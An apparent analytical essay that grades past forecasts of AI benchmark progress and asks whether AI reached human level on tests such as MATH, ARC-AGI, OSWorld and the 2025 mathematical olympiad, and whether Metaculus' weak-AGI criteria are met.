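Out-of-date figures are the easiest problem to fix, because organisers can update them and forecasters can check them. Forecasters can also avoid the straight-line mistake by working in log-odds, and they can read a sample of the questions before judging how hard a test is. They have a reason to take these steps after a bad surprise, and one tournament participant cited the first MATH result as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

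This only helps people who revisit their forecasts. Hypermind's 2023 range for MMLU was again too low and too narrow. The participant who had worried about displaying current scores wondered whether some forecasts were left over from the previous year. People may also apply the lesson too narrowly. In the same months of 2022, tournament participants raised their forecasts for MATH but still predicted very slow growth in training budgets.

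General scepticism about AI probably takes longer to change. The Forecasting Research Institute went back to a few tournament participants in May 2023, two months after GPT-4's release, and most did not want to revise their views. But those conversations were part of a study of catastrophic risks, so they are only indirect evidence about expectations for benchmarks.

Even careful forecasters will keep facing other problems. People design new benchmarks around tasks that current AI cannot do, so scores usually start low and there is little history to extrapolate from. Nobody can know when a new training method will arrive or which tests it will affect most. Developers may also start or stop working on a test at any time.

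Forecasters who have just seen a large jump can overcorrect. Minerva raised the log-odds on MATH by 2.6, but the record rose by only another 0.8 over the next year. On FrontierMath, o3 raised the log-odds by 2.7, and the next year's gain was about 0.8. Epoch's own tests gave o3 18.7%, not 24%, which would make o3's gain somewhat smaller and the next year's larger. A forecaster who expected each jump to repeat within a year would have predicted about 93% on MATH and 83% on FrontierMath. The actual results were 69.6% and 40.7%.

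## When have forecasts been accurate or too high?

Forecasters have also predicted too much progress for reasons other than overcorrecting after a jump. In June 2022, the MATH record far exceeded the forecasts in Steinhardt's first contest, but AI fell about four points short of the median forecast for the contest's test on altered photographs. If forecasters were generally biased toward underestimating AI progress, such results should be rare, but by 2025 they were common.

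### The AI Digest survey

The best example of accurate forecasting is a survey of forecasts for 2025 that Epoch AI analysed. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected the forecasts from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025.

| Question | Record at the time | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55%, or 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
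| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer work) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The median forecasts were almost exactly right on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, where a strong human solution scores 1. On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, they missed by an average of 10 percentage points. Predicting no change from the latest records, including o3's results, would have missed by an average of 30.

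Bad starting figures help explain the errors on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, which went in opposite directions. AI Digest told respondents that the Cybench record was 35%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* explains that AI Digest did not know the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The forecast of 62% was a gain of 1.1 in log-odds over 35%. The same gain from 45% would have given a forecast of 71% and cut the error from 20 points to 11.

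Under the survey's rules, the record on SWE-bench Verified that December was 62%. AI Digest did not count o3's 71.7% because, by its account, OpenAI had used the best of five attempts, so people who started from o3's score started too high. All the models that Epoch AI had run on the benchmark had solved 87% of the problems between them, so a single model would have had to do better than all of them combined to reach the median forecast of 88%.

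The outcomes are a little uncertain too. The RE-Bench result comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and two other strong models might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so its scores are hard to compare over time.

AI Digest recruited most of its respondents through X and its own newsletter. Nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI by their own account, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction. These people already expected fast progress, so their accuracy is poor evidence about forecasters in general. The 8 to 12 Metaculus users who answered each of the same questions made similar errors. Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* lists their forecasts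 as 89.3% for SWE-bench Verified and $16.3 billion for revenue. They came closer on Cybench and OSWorld, forecasting 70.3% and 70.8%.

Survey respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did no better on the benchmark questions than those who expected it later. Their average scores were −0.014 and +0.059 respectively, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, and the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). The survey therefore gives little support for the inference that people who were right about test scores are also right about 2030. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026) mentions this inference but calls it naive. Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did forecast higher benchmark scores, but a person can expect rapid gains on tests and still expect it to come late if they think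 tests are a weak guide to other capabilities.

Respondents forecast less accurately outside the benchmarks. Revenue was nearly twice the median forecast, and the out-of-date starting figure accounts for less than half of the error. Public concern, however, rose much less than respondents expected. Some of the highest forecasts came from people who thought job losses and safety worries would push AI up the list of national problems.

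AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' risks. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time.

### Forecasters who expected more

Ajeya Cotra entered her forecasts on 13 December 2024, about a week before the o3 announcement. She later wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. She still came third in the survey.

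Cotra's revenue forecast was much worse. She predicted about $17 billion, and by her figures the total was $30.5 billion. At first she thought she had misread the question as asking about revenue over the whole year, which did come to about $17 billion. Then she realised that she had simply multiplied the organisers' starting figure by a growth rate. Applying the same growth to the corrected starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given about $24 billion, still clearly too low. She remarked that this reversed the conventional wisdom that people underestimate benchmarks and overestimate usefulness.

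The AI Futures Project, a research group, published an even faster scenario, AI 2027, in April 2025. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures in the first year was about 65% of the predicted pace. The group had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. Revenue was again the exception, as OpenAI reached about $20 billion a year, compared with the predicted $18 billion.

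The 65% figure is an average by category. A plain average over all 15 predictions gives 75%, because seven of them were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The authors preferred to average by category because they considered computing power less informative than what AI can do. By either average, the scenario predicted faster progress than occurred in 2025, but not by a large factor.

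*Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025) reaches a similar verdict on one individual's forecasts. The prediction that AI would reach expert level on MATH by the end of 2023 was nearly right, since the best score that year was 84.3%. Broader predictions were less accurate. The writer had expected AI to regularly fool ordinary judges in a ten-minute conversation by the end of 2022, and to earn an achievement in most randomly chosen video games by the end of 2023. The video game prediction still did not seem fully possible in 2025.

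A forecaster whose predictions are too high one year can be too low the next. In January 2026 Cotra listed tasks that AI might be able to do by the end of the year, and in August she estimated in Planned Obsolescence that AI was reaching them 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. AI was well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics, but only roughly on schedule in video and in logistics, such as organising a child's birthday party.

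### Richard Ngo's list

In 2023 Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, published ten things he thought neural networks would more likely than not do by the end of 2025. He said his own estimates for most of them were closer to two years, and that he had added nine months because other people might judge the results differently. Most of the predictions have no clear threshold for success, so some can't be settled as right or wrong.

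| Prediction | Evidence at the deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Understand their own situation as well as people do | No agreed comparison with people | Open |
| Write better real-world plans than any one person, across many fields | No test this broad | Open |
| Do better than most peer reviewers | Disputed, but many reviews by people are careless | Open, leaning yes |
| Design, code and distribute whole apps, except the most complex | Coding agents could build simple apps with little help | Largely met |
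| Beat anyone at any computer task that takes an office worker ten minutes | The best system failed more than a quarter of OSWorld's tasks | Missed |
| Write award-winning stories and publishable books | The known AI books relied heavily on human guidance | Probably missed |
| Generate coherent five-minute films | Four minutes was still too long in January 2026 | Missed |
| Pass the 2023 tests of whether an AI can copy itself and survive unaided | Evaluators had moved on to other tests | Open |
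| Have romantic or sexual exchanges with 5% of American adults, and strong emotional ties with 1% | Needs a survey that asks this question | Open |
| Cooperate on a task without any training to do so | Agents shared work, usually under instructions | Open |

If Ngo's probabilities were right, at least five of the ten predictions should have come true. One largely did and three probably did not, so reaching five would take four of the six unresolved ones. The clearest misses were on work that demands consistency, either across every small office task or through several minutes of film. In an August 2026 review, Cotra still found no convincing example of a four-minute film with a story and two characters made from a one-paragraph prompt.

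The peer-review prediction shows how much an outcome can depend on the judge. Traders on the Manifold market *Neural nets will out-perform researchers on peer review by end of 2025* gave it a 73% chance in August 2025. The market's creator planned to ask Ngo to compare AI with the median reviewer for a large machine-learning conference on two measures, which reviews people prefer and how many errors each catches. If the two answers differed, the market would settle at 50%.

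One trader objected that most of the value of peer review comes from reviewing the few papers with a serious flaw. An airport scanner that always reports "no bomb" is right almost every time but is still useless. Supporters replied that the median reviewer sets a low standard, and the creator estimated that more than a tenth of the reviews he had looked at made no substantial comment on the paper.

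Ngo also predicted that at the end of 2025 the best people would still be better than AI at writing novels, pursuing a plan reliably over several days, making scientific breakthroughs and doing ordinary manual work. He was right about all four. The longest task that any model could then complete half the time on METR's software tests was just under five hours. His prediction about scientific breakthroughs, which included new theorems, would not have held for much longer, since AI systems proved a series of open mathematical results in 2026.

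### Musk, Amodei and Altman

Predictions by the heads of AI companies reached far more people than any of these lists, and several with a deadline in 2025 failed.

Elon Musk wrote in 2024 that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year". *2025 in AI predictions* grades this as mostly false, but adds that the comparison is awkward because AI is much better at some things than others. In 2025, Musk predicted that digital superintelligence might arrive that year and would arrive by 2026 "for sure".

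Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months. By September it was not, at least in any sense that matters for how much work humans had to do. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress* (2025) cites the miss as a reason to distrust Anthropic's timetable for much more powerful systems. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so Amodei's forecast was too early for his own industry, but he had not limited it to that industry.

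Anthropic expected systems with the abilities of Nobel laureates in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027, a deadline that has not quite passed. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* called this very unlikely but said AI at least that powerful was plausible within five years.

Sam Altman of OpenAI was more careful. In January 2025 he said that "we may see the first AI agents join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies" (quoted in Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard*, 2026). AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss, which seems a little harsh, since Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was bringing in more than $500 million a year by September 2025. But agents sold as general assistants struggled to find regular users, and few companies outside software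 could have shown a change in output. The forecast is also hard to grade because Altman said only that these things "may" happen.

A reader of *The case for AGI by 2030* noticed that some of these dates keep getting pushed back. Almost every year from 2015 to 2025, Musk had said that fully self-driving cars were about a year away. Amodei had said that something close to AGI was two to three years away, and he gave the same estimate about 20 months later. Company heads also gain customers and investors from such predictions, so their statements are poor evidence of what a disinterested forecaster would have expected.

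### Is there a general bias?

Focusing on memorable predictions can make forecasters look biased in either direction. AI Forecast Ledger tracks high-profile predictions, and of the five it has settled, only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad came true. *2025 in AI predictions* also finds mostly overestimates, but its compiler warns that people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to expect a lot from AI. Stories about underestimates are also selective, because Minerva's jump on MATH is much better known than the photograph benchmark from the same contest.

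Broader collections of forecasts look less one-sided. *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), from the annual *State of AI Report*, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the report's 69 forecasts since 2018, all graded by the report itself. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades the main claims of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, which predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three claims as on track, four as too early to settle and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong.

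Surveys that fix their questions in advance and report every answer are better evidence. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did not beat a forecast of no change or an extension of the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. But the medians only slightly outperformed the no-change forecast, and there was no sign that they beat the trend.

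Most of the questions were about other subjects, so this result alone is weak evidence about AI. But the same people could also greatly overestimate progress, as their answers on climate technology show. The superforecasters' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air in 2024 was 32 times the actual amount, and the domain experts' was 60 times.

Dependence between questions makes the AI record thinner than it looks. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five survey benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because they all reflect the same general ability. If the errors on n questions have an average correlation of ρ, they carry roughly as much information about bias as

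n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With a correlation of 0.5, which is only an illustration, five benchmarks are worth 1.7 independent ones, and fifty would be worth just under two. Adding more benchmarks from the same year hardly helps. Adding years does, but there are only a few. Forecasts were much too low in 2022, mixed in 2023, about right in 2025 and too low again in 2026.

The sizes of the errors are more informative than the count. Among the median forecasts from these contests and surveys, the largest overestimate of a benchmark score was about 7 points, on SWE-bench Verified. The largest underestimates were both on MATH, where the forecasts made in 2021 were 38 points too low for June 2022 and 45 points too low for June 2025. Part of this imbalance arises because a low forecast has little room to be too high. The forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, so it could have been at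 most 12.7 points too high, but up to 87 points too low. Still, forecasters who knew that scores had much more room to rise than to fall could have raised their medians, or at least the upper ends of their ranges.

### Scores, revenue, adoption and robots

The direction of the error depends a good deal on what people were forecasting.

The large underestimates of test scores came mostly from people who did not follow AI closely, or from forecasts made just before a new method appeared. One-year forecasts by people who followed the field were often close and sometimes too high. One of the boldest, posted on X, was a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of extremely hard academic questions, by the end of 2025. The best score that *2025 in AI predictions* found was 37.2%.

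Revenue is the only quantity that even the optimists underestimated. AI 2027 overestimated market value, predicting that OpenAI would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, a value the company reached in October.

Predictions about adoption have usually been too high. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That growth shows that his advice was wrong, but it doesn't settle his prediction that AI would read scans better than radiologists. The State of AI Report predicted that a major retailer would make more than 5% of its online sales through AI agents by 2026, but found no evidence that any had.

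Programmers took up AI agents quickly and paid well for them, so a few AI companies could multiply their sales even though most other workplaces adopted AI slowly and changed little.

Forecasts about robots have been the most consistently early, as Musk's promises about self-driving cars show, and cautious forecasters did well. The State of AI Report predicted in 2019 that no self-driving company would drive more than 15 million miles that year, and the highest total it found was Waymo's 1.45 million. *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* describes another correct forecast, that self-driving cars would still be far from universal in 2025 because safety laws would hold them back even if they were safer than human drivers. But the State of AI Report was wrong to forecast that funding for humanoid robots would tail off in 2025 as companies struggled to find a market. Funding rose from $1.4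 billion to $3 billion.

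## Had AI reached human level on broad benchmarks by the end of 2025?

By 31 December 2025, AI systems had reached human level on most of the well-known written tests. They had passed the usual human baselines in general knowledge, science and competition mathematics, and had roughly matched people on simple computer work. People were still better at one set of unfamiliar visual puzzles, and no robot had shown that it could do ordinary housework as well as a person.

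### The scorecard

Several of the year-end scores below come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (11 December 2025). Epoch AI collected the results for OSWorld and RE-Bench. Google reported the leading scores on GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam (without tools) in November, both for Gemini 3 Deep Think. Leading models had little room left to improve on the original MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard and MATH, and OpenAI no longer reported them, so those rows use older results.

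| Benchmark | What it tests | Human baseline, and who set it | Leading AI score by 31 December 2025 | When AI passed the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 34.5% for crowd workers, about 89.8% for specialists (measured and estimated by its creators) | 92.3% | Crowd workers in 2020, specialists in December 2023 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 23 difficult language and reasoning tasks | 67.7% on average, 94.4% for the best raters (its creators) | 93.1% | Average in 2022, best raters not passed |
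| MATH | Competition mathematics | 40% to 90% for a few university students (its creators) | 97.3% on a 500-problem sample | Bottom of the range in June 2022, top by January 2025 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry | 69.7% for experts with PhDs (OpenAI) | 93.8% | September 2024 |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a desktop computer | 72.4% for students (its creators) | 72.6% | End of 2025, by 0.2 points |
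| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems | 1, the level of a strong expert solution (METR) | 1.13 on five of the seven tasks | 2025 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Finding the rule behind coloured grids | 97% and 98% for two testers (its creators) | 90.5% | Not passed |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Harder puzzles of the same kind | 66% for members of the public (ARC Prize) | 54.2% | Not passed |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Extremely hard academic questions | None for the whole test | 41.0%, or 50.0% with web search and code | No baseline to pass |
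| CharXiv Reasoning | Reading charts from scientific papers | 80.5% (its creators) | 82.1%, or 88.7% with code | 2025 |
| Dishwashing | Washing, unloading and stacking dishes | Under 120% of a person's time, with under 1% errors (Barnett and Besiroglu's bet) | No published demonstration | Not passed |

Some of these comparisons are much firmer than others. The gap on GPQA Diamond is about 24 points, so no reasonable change to the prompt or the panel of experts would close it. On OSWorld, the difference is less than one task out of 361, and the human score dates from before the maintainers changed most of the tasks, so the fairest reading is a tie.

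Humanity's Last Exam has no human baseline. Specialists in many fields wrote the questions, and probably no one person could answer half of them, even with a search engine. An AI that scores 50% would therefore far outperform an ordinary person on this test, but it would lose to a panel of specialists if each could reliably answer the questions in their own field.

MMLU was no longer informative by this point. On a multilingual version of the test, GPT-5.2 scored 89.6% and the model it replaced scored 89.5%, although the newer model was much stronger on harder tests.

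### The first two ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 to test whether a system can work out a rule it has never seen. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the test-taker has to apply it to a new grid. The tasks require no language and no knowledge beyond basic ideas such as counting, symmetry and the persistence of objects.

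AI improved slowly on ARC-AGI-1 for years, then very quickly. The winner of a 2020 competition scored 20%. By early 2024 the record was still only about 34%, even though developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold since the competition (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025, *ARC-AGI-2*). In late 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% at an estimated $200 per task and 88% at an estimated $20,000 per task. A year later GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5%, and OpenAI said the cost had fallen roughly 390-fold.

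Chollet and colleagues describe o3's result on ARC-AGI-1 as the first to exceed the nominal human baseline. That baseline must be well below 97% and 98%, the scores of the two people who tried the original private tasks. An AI could therefore be above human level by the nominal baseline but clearly below the level of those two people. Two people are too few to represent people in general, and Chollet and colleagues list the lack of reliable human data among the test's weaknesses.

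ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has much better data on human performance. Its tasks combine several rules, or require the test-taker to apply a rule step by step. The researchers paid 407 people from a wide range of occupations to try candidate tasks in person. On the questions kept for the final test, 66% of attempts succeeded. None of the background factors they recorded, including mathematical training and experience with puzzles, clearly predicted who did well.

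The often-quoted human score of 100% on ARC-AGI-2 means that each task was solved by at least two people, not that any one person solved them all. For comparing AI with the average person, 66% is the more useful figure.

In May 2025, no AI system scored above 3%. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in that year's competition, which strictly limited computing costs, reached 24%. The start-up Poetiq built a program around Google's Gemini 3 Pro that repeatedly checked and revised the model's answers. This raised the model's score from 31% to 54% and its cost from $0.81 to $31 per task. GPT-5.2 Pro then reached 54.2% without such a program, still 12 points below the human average.

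One late result challenged that verdict. In the last week of December, Poetiq reported a score of 75% using GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). But that score was on the public tasks, which developers can study and train on. The 54.2% score was on hidden tasks, so it is better evidence of how AI handled puzzles it had not seen.

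### The 2025 mathematical olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives contestants six problems over two days, each worth seven points. In July 2025, an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental reasoning model from OpenAI each solved five problems completely and scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. IMO's *Results* list 72 gold medals among 630 contestants, so about 11% of the contestants, who are among the world's best school-age mathematicians, scored at least 35.

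Only Google's result was official. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the olympiad's coordinators graded Gemini's solutions by the same criteria as the students'. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), OpenAI did not enter the competition but tested its model on the same problems. Three former olympiad medallists graded its proofs for the company.

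Both systems read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the students' limit of 4.5 hours per session. OpenAI's model had no access to the internet or other tools. Google had given Gemini extra training in proving theorems, high-quality solutions to other problems, and some general tips on olympiad questions. Even so, this was a large change from 2024, when Google's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 earned 28 points, a silver-medal score. Experts had to translate the problems into a formal language for those systems, and the computation took two to three days.

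The official grading covered the proofs but not how the systems produced them. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, the olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, says the organisation could not check how much computing the companies had used or whether any people had helped. The article also notes that AI models often generate many solutions and choose the best, and compares this to several students working separately and then submitting one agreed answer. Gemini did explore several solutions in parallel, so comparing it with a single student is not quite fair. But each system could submit only one answer per problem and had to recognise a valid proof without help from the graders.

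The problems also happened to suit AI. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rates olympiad problems on a scale where 5 is easy and 50 is extremely hard. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes that the five solved problems were rated 5 to 25 and the sixth was rated 50. AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 the year before, and Deep Think had solved one rated 30 in May. The gold-medal score was therefore weak evidence of the hardest mathematics AI could do. Epoch AI was more impressed by the systems' reliability, since they wrote five complete proofs without a logical gap.

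Some of their proofs were inelegant. In the first problem, a person can see that removing a line from one side of a triangle of points leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, which reduces the problem to a simple case. The AI systems needed paragraphs of algebra to prove this. On the sixth problem, neither system found the right answer.

The Sun Malaysia's *Humans outperform AI at top maths contest despite gold level scores* reports that five students earned full marks. In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold*, Marcus ranked the AI score in a tie for 27th place and called a prediction that AI would become a world-class mathematician within a year "pure fantasy". The olympiad result weakly supported that prediction, but Marcus was much too confident in dismissing it, because AI systems began proving long-open theorems the following summer.

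### Four verdicts

By the end of 2025, AI had reached human level if that means its average score beats the average person's. Five tests in the scorecard have results from people without special expertise in the tasks: MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard, OSWorld and the two ARC-AGI tests. The leading AI scores on these tests average 80.5%, while the human scores average 68%, even counting the two unusually good ARC-AGI-1 testers as ordinary people. Much of the gap comes from the crowd workers' low score on MMLU. Without MMLU, AI leads by about 78% to 76%, though using a typical person's score on ARC-AGI-1 would widen the lead.

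**AI had reached specialist level on most tests.** It scored well above the experts on GPQA Diamond and above the strongest student on MATH. It also exceeded METR's expert standard on the RE-Bench tasks it attempted. On MMLU, OpenAI's o1 beat the estimated specialist score by 2.5 points in 2024.

In GDPval, OpenAI's broader test of office tasks from 44 occupations, expert judges compare AI's work with that of professionals. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking won or tied 70.9% of the comparisons. It won 49.8% outright, so whether it outperformed professionals depends partly on how one counts ties. The very best people, including the five students with perfect olympiad scores, also still beat AI on some tests.

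**AI had not reached human level on every subtask by the end of 2025**, and its results on ARC-AGI-2 alone are enough to show this. AI also had weak spots within single tests that a good average can hide, such as the olympiad's sixth problem. The 2022 bet's condition covering every MMLU subject was also still unmet.

By the end of 2025, a single system had almost reached human level on broad benchmarks. The leading scores in the table come from several systems, so the best evidence is how one system scored across the benchmarks. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 92.4% on GPQA Diamond, 82.1% on CharXiv without tools, 86.2% on ARC-AGI-1 and 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2. It also scored 89.6% on multilingual MMLU, almost identical to the specialist estimate for the English version. OpenAI's release announcement included no OSWorld or RE-Bench score, so it did not show whether the model could match people at using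 a computer.

GPT-5.2 met the standard for weak AGI on exams and chart reading but missed it by 13 points on ARC-AGI-2, which tests unfamiliar puzzles. A prediction that AI would reach human-level scores on academic tests by 2025 was therefore correct, and on several tests AI did so more than a year before the deadline. A prediction that also included unfamiliar puzzles was slightly too early. The Metaculus question can have a different answer because it uses its own four tests.

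### Where people were still clearly ahead

Among the tests that AI could take on a computer, ARC-AGI-2 was the clearest case of humans still outperforming AI at the end of 2025. The two human testers also had a substantial lead of about seven points on ARC-AGI-1, but they may have been exceptionally good at such puzzles.

A new benchmark revealed a much larger gap in March 2026. ARC-AGI-3, released by ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet runs with Mike Knoop, is a collection of small games without instructions. People could solve the games the first time they saw them, while the leading models scored below 1%. Those models were newer than GPT-5.2, so very probably no public model from 2025 would have done well. The tests that existed in December 2025 therefore made AI look closer to people at exploring something new than it was.

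Physical work, such as the dishwashing in Barnett and Besiroglu's bet, was the other large exception. Tests such as CharXiv require a model to understand an image, but a robot also has to grip a wet plate and detect when it is slipping, which a broad benchmark of written questions doesn't test.

### What changed in 2026

AI closed most of the remaining gaps on computer-based tests within nine months. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the scores on all three ARC-AGI tests. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) collects other results OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September.

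| Test | End of 2025 | Latest score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 90.5% | 98.5% (GPT-6.2, November) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 54.2% | 95.8% (GPT-6.2, November) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Not yet released | 100% (GPT-6.2, November) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, its hardest problems | 14.6% | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 50.0% | 57.2% (GPT-6 Astra, September) |
| OSWorld | 72.6% | 72.6% on the new OSWorld 2.0 (GPT-6 Astra, September) |

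Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2 by 9 June 2026, far above the human average of 66%. It also scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, just above both original testers. Ten models in ARC Prize's list now share that score, which suggests the test can no longer distinguish between them. A prediction that one system would beat ordinary people on these puzzles by the end of 2025 was therefore wrong by less than six months.

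The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was much smaller, about seven points. The exam still has no proper human baseline, and errors in its questions may limit how high scores can go. The two OSWorld figures are identical by coincidence. OSWorld 2.0 is a different test, so the match does not mean that AI stopped improving at computer work.

Progress was also uneven across developers. The best systems had passed human level on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, but many new models had not. In October, Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 57.5% on ARC-AGI-2, below the human average, and 0.42% on ARC-AGI-3.

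### ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-6 Astra

Each ARC-AGI-3 game shows the player a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and offers a few actions. The player has to discover what the actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. To keep AI from memorising the games, ARC Prize released only 25 of the 135 and gave the hidden ones different mechanics. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation had begun to suspect memorisation when Gemini 3 used the correct colour code for the earlier tests without being told it.

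The score depends on how many actions the AI needs compared with people. For each level, it is

(human actions / AI actions)²

with a cap on the extra credit for beating the human figure. If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 20, the AI gets 25% for that level. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last is worth 5/15. An AI that completed only the first level of every game, as efficiently as people, would score about 6.7%.

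The leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% when ARC-AGI-3 launched, so they had either failed most of the easy first levels or needed far more actions than people. The next releases did no better, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% in early July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% two weeks later, and GPT-6 Astra almost completed the test in September.

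Astra has two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes to two ways of connecting the same model to the games. In the Standard setup, only the notes Astra chooses to write down carry over between requests, so it may have to work out the same thing again. In the Provider Adapter setup, OpenAI's software preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long conversations so that Astra can keep using earlier work.

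The difference comes mainly from what information the model retains. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter setup, compared with 35.2% in the Standard one. On the games it solved in both setups, keeping its reasoning also cut token use by 49%.

ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard setup, which is also useful for comparing models because every developer gets the same interface. For a comparison with people, the higher score seems fairer, because human players remember what they were thinking between moves. The Provider Adapter also differs from a program written to play these particular games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that, before the launch, one such program raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

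ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public to set the human baseline. In the Provider Adapter setup, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This median excludes players who failed a level, so it is a higher standard than the average person. The claim that "humans" score 100% should be read as carefully as on ARC-AGI-2, because a game qualified if at least two of the ten people who tried it completed it.

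The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each. ARC Prize paid its human players much less, roughly $13 per game attempted before bonuses. It considers Astra's result a major step but does not call the model AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which the real world often lacks.

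## Has the Metaculus definition of weak AGI been met?

Metaculus still listed its question on weak AGI as open in the autumn of 2026, and no resolution had been reported by early December. On a lenient reading, AI systems have passed three of the question's four tests. The remaining test is an old video game. No single system is known to have passed all four.

### What the question requires

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded Metaculus, set the question in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). The text, as Metaculus (2023) gives it, asks for a "single unified software system" that can do four things a typical college-educated person would find easy:

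- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver Loebner Prize
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd test, which is about what pronouns refer to
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of an SAT, the US college admissions test, from about 2015 to 2020, using only images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
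- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play

"Unified" means the system can, for example, explain its answer to an SAT problem or describe what is happening in the game while it plays. Four specialised programs behind one interface would not qualify. The rule is less clear about a language model that writes and trains its own game-playing program, which today's coding agents could plausibly do.

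A public demonstration or a credible statement from developers that their system meets the conditions would settle the question. If people disagree, Aguirre and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote.

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, counted three of the tests as passed. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd test to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4, which left only the Atari game. Even if all three results are valid, they come from different models, so they don't show that one system passed all three tests. Some of the results also don't meet the question's criteria as written.

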